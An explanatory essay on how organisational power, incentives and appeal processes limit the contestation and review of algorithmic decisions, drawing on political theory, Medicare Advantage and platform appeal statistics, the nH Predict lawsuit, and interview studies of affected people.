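# How organisational power and politics limit the contestation and review of algorithmic decisions

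## What does it mean to contest an algorithmic decision, and where does organisational power enter?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes alone or that an employee makes after seeing a software score or recommendation. Welfare agencies use these decisions to find suspected fraud, banks to grant or refuse loans, health insurers to approve treatment, and online platforms to suspend accounts. Many of these organisations also offer the affected person some protection, such as a way to appeal, a human who checks the result, or a stored record of how the decision was made.

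These safeguards should catch mistakes, and sometimes they do. How often depends on the software and on the organisation using it: who has the means to object, what an employee risks by disagreeing with a score, who chose what the software measures, and what managers do when they learn that it goes wrong. Political scientists studied questions like these long before software scored benefit claims, and their vocabulary applies fairly well here.

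### A stopped benefit, from decision to correction

Dana, a hypothetical claimant, receives a monthly housing benefit. Every month the agency's software compares claimants' declared income with payroll records and gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, meant to show how likely fraud is. Dana's employer has accidentally entered her job twice, so her income appears doubled and her claim scores 87. Claims that score above 80 go to a caseworker with a recommendation to stop payment.

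The caseworker is a frontline worker, an employee who deals directly with cases or people. The rules let her stop the benefit, ask for payslips first, or leave the payments running. This freedom to choose between permitted actions is her discretion. Leaving the payments running would be an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. She has a long queue and approves the stop in forty seconds. The system keeps a log of the inputs, the score, the time, and who approved the decision.

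Contestation is an explicit challenge to a decision, or to the system behind it, that demands a reason, a correction or a change. When Dana gets a letter from an agency and phones to say it has her income wrong, she is already contesting its decision. If she then sends in a form, she starts an appeal, which is contestation through a formal route that can replace the decision. Review is a fresh examination of a case. It can follow an appeal, but an agency can also review a random sample of cases that nobody has complained about.

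The reviewer compares Dana's payslips with the payroll file, finds the duplicate and restores the benefit with arrears. Her case now counts towards the agency's reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change in whole or in part. If the reviewer had only reopened the log, seen the 87 and signed, with no payslips to check and no real chance of reaching another result, that would have been a symbolic review. Even though Dana's benefit has been restored, the matching rule still can't recognise a duplicate entry, so it will produce the same error for someone else next month.

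### What counts as contesting

People agree less about contestability, the ability to contest a decision, than its popularity in ethics guidelines suggests. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied responses to a 2019 Australian government discussion paper that proposed it as a principle of its own. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 touched on it. Some respondents treated contestability as a democratic right, valuable in itself, while others saw it as a means to something else, such as fairness or accountability. Most agreed that it protects individuals against a more powerful decision-maker, and most expected it to work like existing challenges to human decisions: internal review by the organisation that made the decision, then external review by a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court.

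The sample leans heavily towards companies and academics, so it is weak evidence of what benefit claimants want. But according to the submissions, contestation protects people only if someone starts a challenge, and the people with the most at stake often have the least time, money and knowledge to do it. Lyons and colleagues therefore call contestation a last line of defence, and warn that governments have cited the existence of appeals as a reason to resist wider oversight.

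Contestation is easily confused with explanation and recourse. An explanation tells a person why the agency decided as it did, whereas contestation questions whether the decision was correct. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that scholars have conflated the two, though a loan applicant can understand a refusal and still have no way to challenge it. Recourse is advice on how to get a different result next time, for instance by paying off a debt. Advice to earn less would be a form of recourse for Dana, but it would not help her. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision is right, whereas a person contesting it believes it is wrong.

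Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, reserve the word contestation for explicit demands on identifiable people or institutions, so quietly working around a system does not count. A driver who learns to trick a dispatch app resists it, but nobody at the company has to answer him.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats contesting as the ability to alter a decision already taken, and requires only evidence of a serious possibility of error to open a review. One payslip that doesn't match the payroll file would be enough. The paper notes that contesting is more complicated when a human has the final say, because Dana would then also need to know how the caseworker interpreted the 87.

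### Six steps, and what small losses do to them

Lyons and colleagues put together a rough sequence from the submissions: decision, notice, explanation, a route to challenge, review, and new decision. We get six steps by dividing this sequence according to what has to go right for the affected person and adding what happens to everyone else.

1. **The person learns of the decision.** Letters go to old addresses, or leave out the part that software played. The AI Now Institute, a research group whose reports Lyons and colleagues cite, found US state agencies that gave no notice at all, or too little information about how to appeal.
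2. **The person sees it as wrong.** This takes information as well as suspicion. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, recount the case of twelve Houston teachers who, with their union, took their school district to court over a statistical rating of their performance that the district had used to end contracts. The company behind the rating kept its method as a trade secret, and the teachers successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge the result.
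3. **The person files a challenge.** In a survey of social media users that the same 2019 paper describes, some of those who had not appealed said they didn't know how. Others expected no reply.
4. **The challenge reaches a reviewer with authority.** A helpline employee who can only resend the letter has none. Formal bodies differ too: in Australian administrative law a merits review can make a fresh decision, while a court on judicial review can only ask whether the process was lawful and, if not, order the agency to decide again.
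5. **The person wins.** A serious possibility of error may open a review, but the reviewer still has to be persuadable.
6. **The organisation corrects the fault for others.** Somebody has to notice that Dana's duplicate is a pattern, and has to be able to change the matching rule.

Suppose the agency wrongly stops 1,000 benefits in a month. The shares below are invented, and none looks scandalous on its own.

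| Step | Share who pass it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the decision | 90% | 900 |
| Sees it as wrong | 70% | 630 |
| Files a challenge | 50% | 315 |
| Reaches a reviewer with authority | 80% | 252 |
| Wins | 70% | 176 |

Because each share applies only to the people who passed the step before, the shares multiply: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 comes to about 0.176. Some 824 wrong decisions stand. The agency's own statistics would look quite different, since 176 successes out of 315 appeals is a reversal rate of 56 per cent, which a spokesperson could present as proof that appeals work. (Real appeal figures need more careful handling than this.)

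Getting more people to file would increase corrections more than improving notice would. Perfect notice would raise the number of corrections from 176 to 196. If everyone who saw an error filed, the number would rise to 353, assuming the shares at later stages stayed the same. They might not, because the same reviewers would have twice as many forms to handle.

The sixth step works on a larger scale. If the fault persists all year, the agency makes 12,000 wrong stops and corrects about 2,100. If somebody repairs the matching rule at the end of March, that prevents 9,000 of those wrong stops. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) accordingly recommends that organisations periodically review recurring issues and state publicly how appeals have changed policy. Successful individual appeals don't bring about such changes by themselves. Lyons and colleagues give the example of Australia's "robo-debt"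 scheme, in which the government matched tax and welfare data to raise debts against benefit recipients. A tribunal overturned debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action.

### Who has to answer to whom

The robo-debt tribunal had no way to make the agency answer for the system as a whole. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) helps to locate this kind of gap. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Dana's case, the actor is the agency, and the forum might be a tribunal, an audit office, a parliamentary committee or a journalist.

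People most readily leave out the last element, the possibility of consequences. Bovens argues that this possibility, whether or not anyone acts on it, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums have no power to punish. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and recommend a remedy; parliament can then press the minister, who presses the head of the agency. By the same reasoning, transparency falls short of accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body having to scrutinise it.

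Bovens was not writing about software, but in his model logs and scores would supply only part of the first stage, information. Dana's log can show that her claim scored 87 and that a caseworker approved the stop within forty seconds. It contains no justification for setting the threshold at 80, and it gives nobody a right to ask for one. A tribunal would have little to ask about without the log, but the questioning, the judgement and the consequences have to come from people with the standing to supply them.

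Pi and colleagues, who examined 43 real disputes over AI systems, apply the model from the other direction, treating people who contest a system as a forum that calls the organisation to account. This stretches Bovens's model a little, because Dana can question and judge the agency but has hardly any power to impose consequences on it. Pi and colleagues' own phrase, "accountability-seeking", seems a better description, since challengers spend much of their effort looking for a forum with more power than they have alone.

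The caseworker is also an actor in a second accountability relationship, in which the forum is her manager. The manager can read the same log, ask why she took so long or departed from the recommendation, and act on her answer that afternoon. The same record can therefore make a caseworker highly accountable to her manager while leaving the agency barely accountable to Dana.

### Three forms of power

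**Winning an open dispute.** The political scientist Robert Dahl described power as A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He studied it in New Haven by recording who proposed measures, who blocked them and who prevailed. If the caseworkers' union asks the agency to raise the fraud threshold from 80 to 90, and management refuses and the threshold stays, anyone can see from the minutes that management won.

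**Keeping a matter off the agenda.** Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that a study of open disputes misses the issues that never become disputes. They called it "nondecision-making" when decisions are confined to safe issues by manipulating values, institutions and procedures. The agency's appeal form might have boxes for a wrong address, a wrong income and a missing document, but no box for the matching rule. Every appeal could then get a fair hearing without anyone considering the rule. Possibly nobody planned this and the boxes date from an old paper form. Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, allows that procedures can keep an issue out even where no individual has chosen to exclude it.

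Lukes himself added that power may work best by shaping what people regard as a grievance, so that no conflict arises because they see their situation as natural or as their own fault. Suppose Dana's letter says the stop resulted from a data check. She assumes that computers don't get sums wrong, decides that she must have filled something in badly, and borrows the rent from her sister. No form could record a complaint from her because she doesn't have one. Lyons and colleagues similarly worry that people who think technology is objective may never consider that a decision could be wrong.

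The third form is the hardest to demonstrate. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst. Lukes replies that people must identify their own interests, while reasonably free of the power in question. This suggests a rough test for the benefit case, which is to give claimants independent advice and a copy of the payroll entries, and see how many who had accepted the letter then appeal. Lukes (2012), a short encyclopedia entry on power, also sets out a rival reading of silence from James Scott, who studied slavery and serfdom and held that subordinate people often know very well that they have been wronged and hide this knowledge to survive. The number of appeals cannot show whether a claimant who keeps quiet believes the letter, fears what the agency will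 do next, or has checked her payslips and found that the agency was right.

### Power, internal politics and incentives

Explanations of why reviewers go along with scores tend to blur incentives, internal politics and power. Incentives are the rewards and penalties attached to what an individual does, such as a quota of thirty cases a day. Internal politics is the bargaining among units and managers, for example over how high to set that quota, or between a fraud team that wants more stops and an appeals team that has to deal with them. Power is the capacity to prevail over others against their interests, openly or by the less visible routes above, such as the ability to impose the quota on caseworkers who object. An incentive can also continue to affect what people do after it has stopped serving its purpose, even when nobody in particular wants the result.

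Bachrach and Baratz define power more strictly than Lukes does, which makes their definition useful for analysing a single employee. On their account, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B complies for fear of losing something B values more than what defiance would have gained. A caseworker who believes Dana but approves stopping the payment because overrides count against her at appraisal is subject to power in this sense. If she approves it because she finds the score convincing, Bachrach and Baratz would call this authority rather than power. If the software stops the payment whatever she does, that is closer to force, because she has no choice.

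They also insist that holding the instruments of power is not the same as having power. A reviewer's written authority to override is one such instrument, but it may be of little use if she would lose a promotion for using it. If reviewers uphold 96 stops out of 100, that could reflect an accurate score, a punishing quota, or an argument the fraud team won two years ago about what reviewers may look at. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that isn't in the log, starting with how many of the 96 stops were right.

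## How often are decisions challenged, and what do reversal rates show?

About 33 million Americans receive Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, through private insurers, an arrangement known as Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of them need the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorisation, for some services. A patient who is refused can appeal to the insurer, or have a doctor do it. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but most refusals never reach that stage.

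KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a US health policy research organisation, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. Insurers then fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials under appeal. That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while more than 3.6 million denials went unappealed.

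Appeal and reversal rates vary widely among insurers. Members of Kaiser, which is unusual in running its own hospitals, appealed 1.6 per cent of denials, compared with 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser overturned 51.0 per cent of appealed denials, and Centene 95.5 per cent. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, people appealed 6.4 per cent of denials in 2022 and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. But traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for only a few services, such as non-emergency ambulance journeys, so we can't tell from its lower reversal rate whether its reviewers get more decisions right.

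All these figures cover every denial, whether or not an algorithm influenced it. Some may have come from a nurse who refused a request unaided or a clerk who found a form missing. KFF notes that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the totals do not separate those cases. The figures describe the appeal system that an algorithmic denial would enter, but they don't measure how often the algorithms are wrong.

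### Why the 2025 figure is lower

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a Medicare Advantage reversal rate of 67 per cent for 2025. This is lower than KFF's earlier figure, but KFF calculated the two differently, and the difference in method could account for much of the gap. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that insurers had started defending more of their denials.

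The 2024 figure covers urgent and non-urgent requests across the whole market, and KFF calculated it from the number of appeals. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, and the reports KFF could find for them account for 69 per cent of Medicare Advantage enrolment. These insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each percentage by enrolment. Under federal guidance, insurers should also combine internal and external appeals in the percentages they publish, whereas the older data cover appeals to the insurer itself.

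Weighting alone can change the reversal rate substantially. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One decides 9,000 appeals and reverses 90 per cent of them, and the other decides 1,000 and reverses 40 per cent. Together they reverse 85 per cent of appeals, but the rate weighted by enrolment is only 65 per cent, because the insurer with few appeals counts as much as the other. Kaiser may well have lowered the real figure in this way, because it reversed 40 per cent in 2025 and its members hardly ever appealed in 2024.

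The same analysis gives reversal rates of 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance. Unlike Medicare Advantage, neither automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. KFF reports that the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has suggested that the prospect of this automatic review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to examine their own denials more closely on first appeal. If so, reversal rates depend partly on whether an outside reviewer will check the insurer's appeal decisions.

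### Skilled nursing and naviHealth

Software has attracted the most attention in post-acute care, the nursing and therapy given after a hospital stay. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processes requests for insurers. It uses artificial intelligence to examine people's care needs, according to a report by the news outlet STAT cited by the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of those appealed. The contractor naviHealth processed half of all requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers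 that processed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 per cent of the skilled nursing denials that its members appealed, the trade outlet Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. At that rate, filing an appeal was nearly enough to win it, and the appeal staff were hardly separating good denials from bad ones. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and it was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

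Reversal rates were different for appeals over more intensive care. The same 19 insurers reversed 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14 per cent at one insurer to 86 per cent at another, although they must all follow Medicare's coverage rules. Differences in patients and paperwork may explain some of this range, and some probably comes from how willing each insurer's appeal staff are to contradict a colleague or contractor.

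### What the unappealed denials could contain

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, people appealed 11.5 per cent of denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed about 9.3 per cent of all denials and failed to reverse about 2.2 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the other 88.5 per cent would have been reversed on appeal.

If every denial had been appealed, between 9.3 and 97.8 per cent would have been reversed. The range runs from 9.3 per cent if all the additional appeals had failed to 97.8 per cent if they had all succeeded, since 2.2 per cent of denials were appealed unsuccessfully. Without further evidence or assumptions, any figure in this range is possible.

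| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Reversed, as a share of all denials | Possible share reversed if everyone appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Kaiser only, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 99.2% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% to 95.4% |

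The width of each range is the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both ends by the same amount. Narrowing the range would take more appeals or other evidence about the unappealed cases.

Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and a doctor with strong records has more reason to do so. The cases that reach a reviewer may therefore differ systematically from those that don't, which is known as the selection problem. If appeals were chosen at random, it would be reasonable to conclude that about 80.7 per cent of all denials would be overturned if appealed.

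Insurers with the same appeal and reversal rates can have very different error rates. Suppose two insurers each issue 1,000 denials. The first gets 100 wrong, and doctors are good at spotting which, so they appeal 90 of the wrong denials and only 10 of the correct ones. Reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The second insurer gets 900 wrong, but only 100 patients appeal, more or less at random, and 90 of them win. Both insurers report 1,000 denials, 100 appeals and a reversal rate of 90 per cent.

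Selection can also work in the other direction, because someone too ill to deal with the paperwork may have an excellent case. A low number of appeals is therefore not evidence that the unchallenged denials were sound.

### Reversals without errors, and errors without reversals

A reviewer can overturn a denial that was correct when the insurer issued it. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. If a clinic forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the insurer can properly deny the request and later approve it. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made a similar complaint about the June 2026 reports. According to Becker's, it said the inspector general had disregarded missing documentation and other administrative reasons for denials.

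Many denials that nobody appeals may also be right. The plan may not cover the service, or the patient and doctor may accept a cheaper alternative. KFF found that only 6 per cent of denials of in-network claims in the ACA Marketplace in 2023 involved medical necessity, while 18 per cent were for administrative reasons and 12 per cent were for exceeding benefit limits. Those claims were mostly bills for care already given, so the mix in prior authorisation could be quite different. A clinic may also skip the appeal and send a new request that includes a scan missing from the first. If the insurer records this as a separate request and approves it, the patient gets the treatment, but the original denial still counts as unappealed.

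Checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone objected to them, avoids the selection problem. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts examined every file, and physicians read the medical records in a subset. HHS OIG estimated that 13 per cent of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

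In 2019 insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed denials, far above the error rate found in the audit, but the two figures are compatible. People appealed 7.5 per cent of denials, so reversals came to at least 6 per cent of all denials. If each reversal corrected a real error, the audit's remaining errors would equal about 7 per cent of all denials. The error rate among the 92.5 per cent that nobody appealed would then be around 8 per cent, a tenth of the reversal rate. This reconciliation is only rough because the audit covered one week and a subset of insurers, and its sample of 250 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points.

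The audit also found fault with some of the insurers' denials. In some cases, insurers cited insufficient documentation although the records already on file supported the request. They also applied their own clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. If the 2019 share of 13 per cent had held in 2024, about 530,000 denials would have met the coverage rules, more than the 380,000 that insurers reversed on appeal.

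### The alleged 90 per cent error rate

The best-known figure in this area, "a 90% error rate", is an allegation in a lawsuit. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), eight plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using naviHealth's nH Predict software to cut off post-acute care. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The plaintiffs say that the software estimates how much care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of six million others, and that UnitedHealth knows about the error rate. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

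The plaintiffs base their claimed 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict on an allegation that over 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. Even if the figure is correct, it covers only people who appealed. Measuring the tool's error rate would require comparing its predictions with the care that patients turned out to need, including patients for whom it predicted enough care or too much.

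The plaintiffs' 0.2 per cent appeal rate comes from the HealthCare.gov market, not Medicare Advantage. Their footnote cites KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which found that people who bought insurance through HealthCare.gov appealed less than 0.2 per cent of denied in-network claims. Insurers upheld 59 per cent of the appealed denials, so the reversal rate in that study was about 41 per cent, far below 90 per cent. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.5 per cent of denials overall in 2024 and 18 per cent of denials for skilled nursing admissions in June 2024.

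The two allegations combined are also a poor measure of error. If 0.2 per cent of patients appealed and 90 per cent of them won, the appeals would have reversed 0.18 per cent of denials. If everyone had appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. A lower appeal rate strengthens the plaintiffs' argument that UnitedHealth can rely on patients not to appeal, but it also makes the reversal rate a weaker guide to the denials that were never appealed.

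UnitedHealth denies both allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) says that the claim about reversals appears to concern market-wide data that go beyond its own plans. According to The Hospitalist, a naviHealth spokesperson said that the company did not use the model to make coverage determinations. The court has dismissed most of the original claims. The rest were still pending in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

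The inspector general's 97 per cent figure for naviHealth is better evidence than anything in the complaint because it comes from an official review, but it isn't an error rate either. It also covers only admissions. LeadingAge, an association that represents care providers, notes in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that facilities must submit another two to four requests on average to continue a patient's stay, and that the inspector general's report leaves these out.

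Several of the plaintiffs are complaining about those later cut-offs, and by their own account they often lost their appeals. Darlene Buckner won admission to a nursing facility within a day of appealing. But Carol Clemens lost three appeals against the end of her coverage, and Frank Perry lost four. Glennette Kell won her first appeal, but UnitedHealth had sent her a new denial the day before the ruling, and she lost the next two. Lawyers choose plaintiffs for their stories, so these cases are not a representative sample. They do suggest that success in appealing for admission may be a poor guide to success later in a stay, and that even a successful appeal may secure only a short period of care.

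### Appeals to online platforms

Online platforms handle far more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. In two years, users appealed 165 million such decisions through the platforms' internal procedures, and platforms reversed 30 per cent, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures also combine automated and human decisions.

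The platforms' 30 per cent reversal rate is well below the Medicare Advantage rate, but this doesn't show that platforms make fewer mistakes than insurers. Objecting to a deleted post usually takes much less work than assembling medical records, so more people with weak cases may appeal. The rate also varies with the period and the companies covered. In a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the reports of very large platforms that they reversed 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The figures are self-reported, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the complaints.

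Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of "default decisions", in which the centre finds for the user on procedural grounds because the platform failed to send the disputed content. These outcomes have little to do with whether the platform was right.

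## Why are logs, scores and explanations not enough for the person affected?

In an early 1980s article subtitled *Naming, Blaming, Claiming*, the American law and society scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how an injury becomes a dispute. Naming is recognising that something has harmed you. Blaming is holding a person or organisation responsible, which turns the harm into a grievance. Claiming is asking them for a remedy. If they refuse all or part of it, there is a dispute. Many harms never become disputes, so courts and tribunals see only some of those that do.

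With an algorithmic decision, the affected person depends on the organisation at all three steps. Dana can easily notice that her benefit has stopped, but she might not notice a slight underpayment or a score that has moved her down a waiting list. To blame the agency's matching rule rather than herself, she needs payroll entries that the agency holds. She then has to make her claim against the same agency, which helps pay her rent and will decide her next application. A good explanation helps with naming and, up to a point, with blaming, but it does much less for someone who knows what went wrong and is afraid to say so.

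### Depending on the people you challenge

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how people challenge official decisions about land and housing. They interviewed 29 people near Chennai in southern India and 15 in Greater Boston. The Indian participants included charity workers, officials and 20 applicants for free land deeds. The applicants were all from the Irula, an officially recognised Indigenous community. The Boston participants included six people who had sought or held housing assistance, along with case managers, lawyers and housing authority staff. Neither service used algorithms for these decisions, so the study can only suggest what would happen in a service that did.

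The researchers concluded that clear information was necessary but insufficient. One Boston applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, appealed successfully after the housing authority refused her priority status. She still didn't know why it had refused her, but her case manager had understood the reason and guided her through the appeal. When the interviewers asked if she would appeal again, she said no, because she didn't want to bother anybody and was grateful to be in the country.

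Applicants near Chennai had more concrete reasons to be afraid than those in Boston. Residents of one village said the village council leader had moved them down the government housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. Some women felt they couldn't speak well or bravely enough to meet officials alone. Still, applicants there were generally willing to contest decisions, especially as a group. Several families would sign one letter, or a coordinator from the charity would go with them to a meeting. In Boston, fear more often kept people from appealing at all. The two places differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but having others with them seems to have made it easier for the Indian applicants to contest decisions despite the threat.

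### Persuading a human reviewer

People who do appeal have to convince whoever hears their case. A Boston lawyer told Karusala and colleagues that hearings may start from the unfair presumption that the housing authority has no reason to misstate the facts, while the tenant, who could lose a home, does. He therefore coached clients to avoid outbursts and answer briefly, as lawyers and hearing officers do.

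Lawyers also changed what the clients said. A tenant without a lawyer might apologise and promise that the incident won't happen again. A lawyer would explain that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and describe how a doctor would adjust the medication to prevent another incident. Both are responding to the same explanation from the authority, but the lawyer's answer gives the authority a reason to let the tenant stay. Another lawyer said that tenants don't legally have to use the phrase "reasonable accommodation" to ask for an adjustment for a disability, but that agencies may not help unless they hear it.

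One applicant said that status mattered too. The housing authority had told her twice that she had failed to answer a request for updated information. The second time, she brought in housing lawyers, city councillors and news channels. In her experience, officials listened once someone who could cause them trouble spoke for her.

A hearing officer disagreed, saying she decided on legal grounds rather than on how people came across. She may be right about her own decisions. But if a legal ground comes up only when somebody knows to raise it, even an impartial officer will rule more often for people who have been coached. The study didn't compare outcomes with and without help, so we can't estimate the size of the advantage from it. The researchers also found some participants through lawyers and case managers, so people who manage alone are probably underrepresented.

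### What affected people ask for

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked people what they would need to contest an algorithmic decision. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read an invented letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal holiday rental and mentioned a possible penalty of up to 21,750 euros. The letter disclosed that the city used artificial intelligence to find such rentals, and it gave them six weeks to object by telephone.

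The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not put into use as of January 2024. The system would estimate the probability that a reported address was being rented illegally. Participants also received an information sheet that explained their own score as a list of factors and weights, such as +3.87 for the street code, +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, and +0.63 for floor area.

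The participants all wanted most to know why the city had flagged them, and they couldn't learn this from the weights. One asked for a concrete reason and then said, "Don't give me these numbers." A homeowner can't refute a street code. Even a list that described the calculation perfectly might contain no allegation the homeowner could answer, such as a date on which guests supposedly stayed.

Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to know about the model and the choices its developers made. For most people, questioning the system became relevant only if they had never rented out the property. Someone with a licence can send a copy, but proving that no guests came is much harder.

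Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen and could deal with unclear cases. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who knew of similar cases and could question the city for them. They thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group. One said that if she were the only person she knew with such a letter, she wouldn't start by trying to discredit the AI. Most also agreed that finding the system's mistakes should not be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took.

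The participants were responding to a hypothetical letter, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. A few said they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview. If educated property owners facing a large penalty would skip the explanation and ask for an adviser, publishing more detail seems unlikely to help people with fewer resources much.

### From explanation to evidence

*Beyond Explanation* bases its proposal on the difference between being told a reason and being able to check it. An applicant told that her risk score was 0.73 can't verify the inputs, compare herself with similar applicants, or find out what would have changed the result. The paper calls access to the material needed for these checks an evidentiary right. It distinguishes this right from four other things a person may lack: a reason for the decision, a forum, standards by which the forum decides,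 and a remedy that the organisation carries out.

The main proposal is a right to test the system with changed inputs. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the affected person could ask for access to a test version of the software and submit up to 50 variations of their case. They would see the resulting scores, but not the model's code or training data. This would let them choose which factors to examine, rather than rely on an explanation that covers only the factors the organisation chose to mention.

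In the paper's invented example, Maria, aged 58, applies for an engineering job and scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. Because the change lifts her score above the pass mark, she has grounds for an appeal, and the employer must justify the difference. The result would not automatically count as discrimination or win her the job. A large shift in her ranking could also justify an appeal, even if she remained below the pass mark.

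Dana could use the same right to test her score with one of the two identical jobs removed. If it fell from 87 to 12, she would know that the second entry had caused the stop, though she would still need payslips to show that it was a duplicate. But she probably couldn't run the test herself. The paper would let only licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems, in case fraudsters used the tests to learn how to avoid detection, so Dana, like the tenants in Boston, would first have to find someone to help her. The paper accepts that most people may need professional help even where they can run tests themselves, and suggests standard sets of tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services.

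### Do the court cases support a right to test?

The paper's evidence comes from 168 legal disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and challengers with no access succeeded in 1 of 11. The author says this gap almost certainly reflects selection. For example, lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure.

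The paper's measure of access adds to the problem. One person coded all the cases. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs made specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. People with good cases can usually be more specific, so the measure partly reflects how good the case was. The coding is also inconsistent in places. The text describes the challengers as having access in failed cases involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but the appendix lists all three cases as having none.

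Six lawsuits against online platforms, including *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Herrick v. Grindr*, failed even though, according to *Beyond Explanation*, the algorithms had received full scrutiny. The paper attributes the losses mainly to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. It concludes that a challenger must first obtain evidence and then have a claim that the law recognises.

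These cases illustrate the second gate, but they are poor evidence for a right to test, because the judges seem to have assumed that the plaintiffs' descriptions of the algorithms were accurate rather than examining the algorithms. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, one of the six, the US Supreme Court took the allegations in the complaint as true and held, without needing Section 230, that they still didn't amount to aiding terrorism. The other five also appear to have ended on motions to dismiss, before the companies would normally have had to hand over internal documents.

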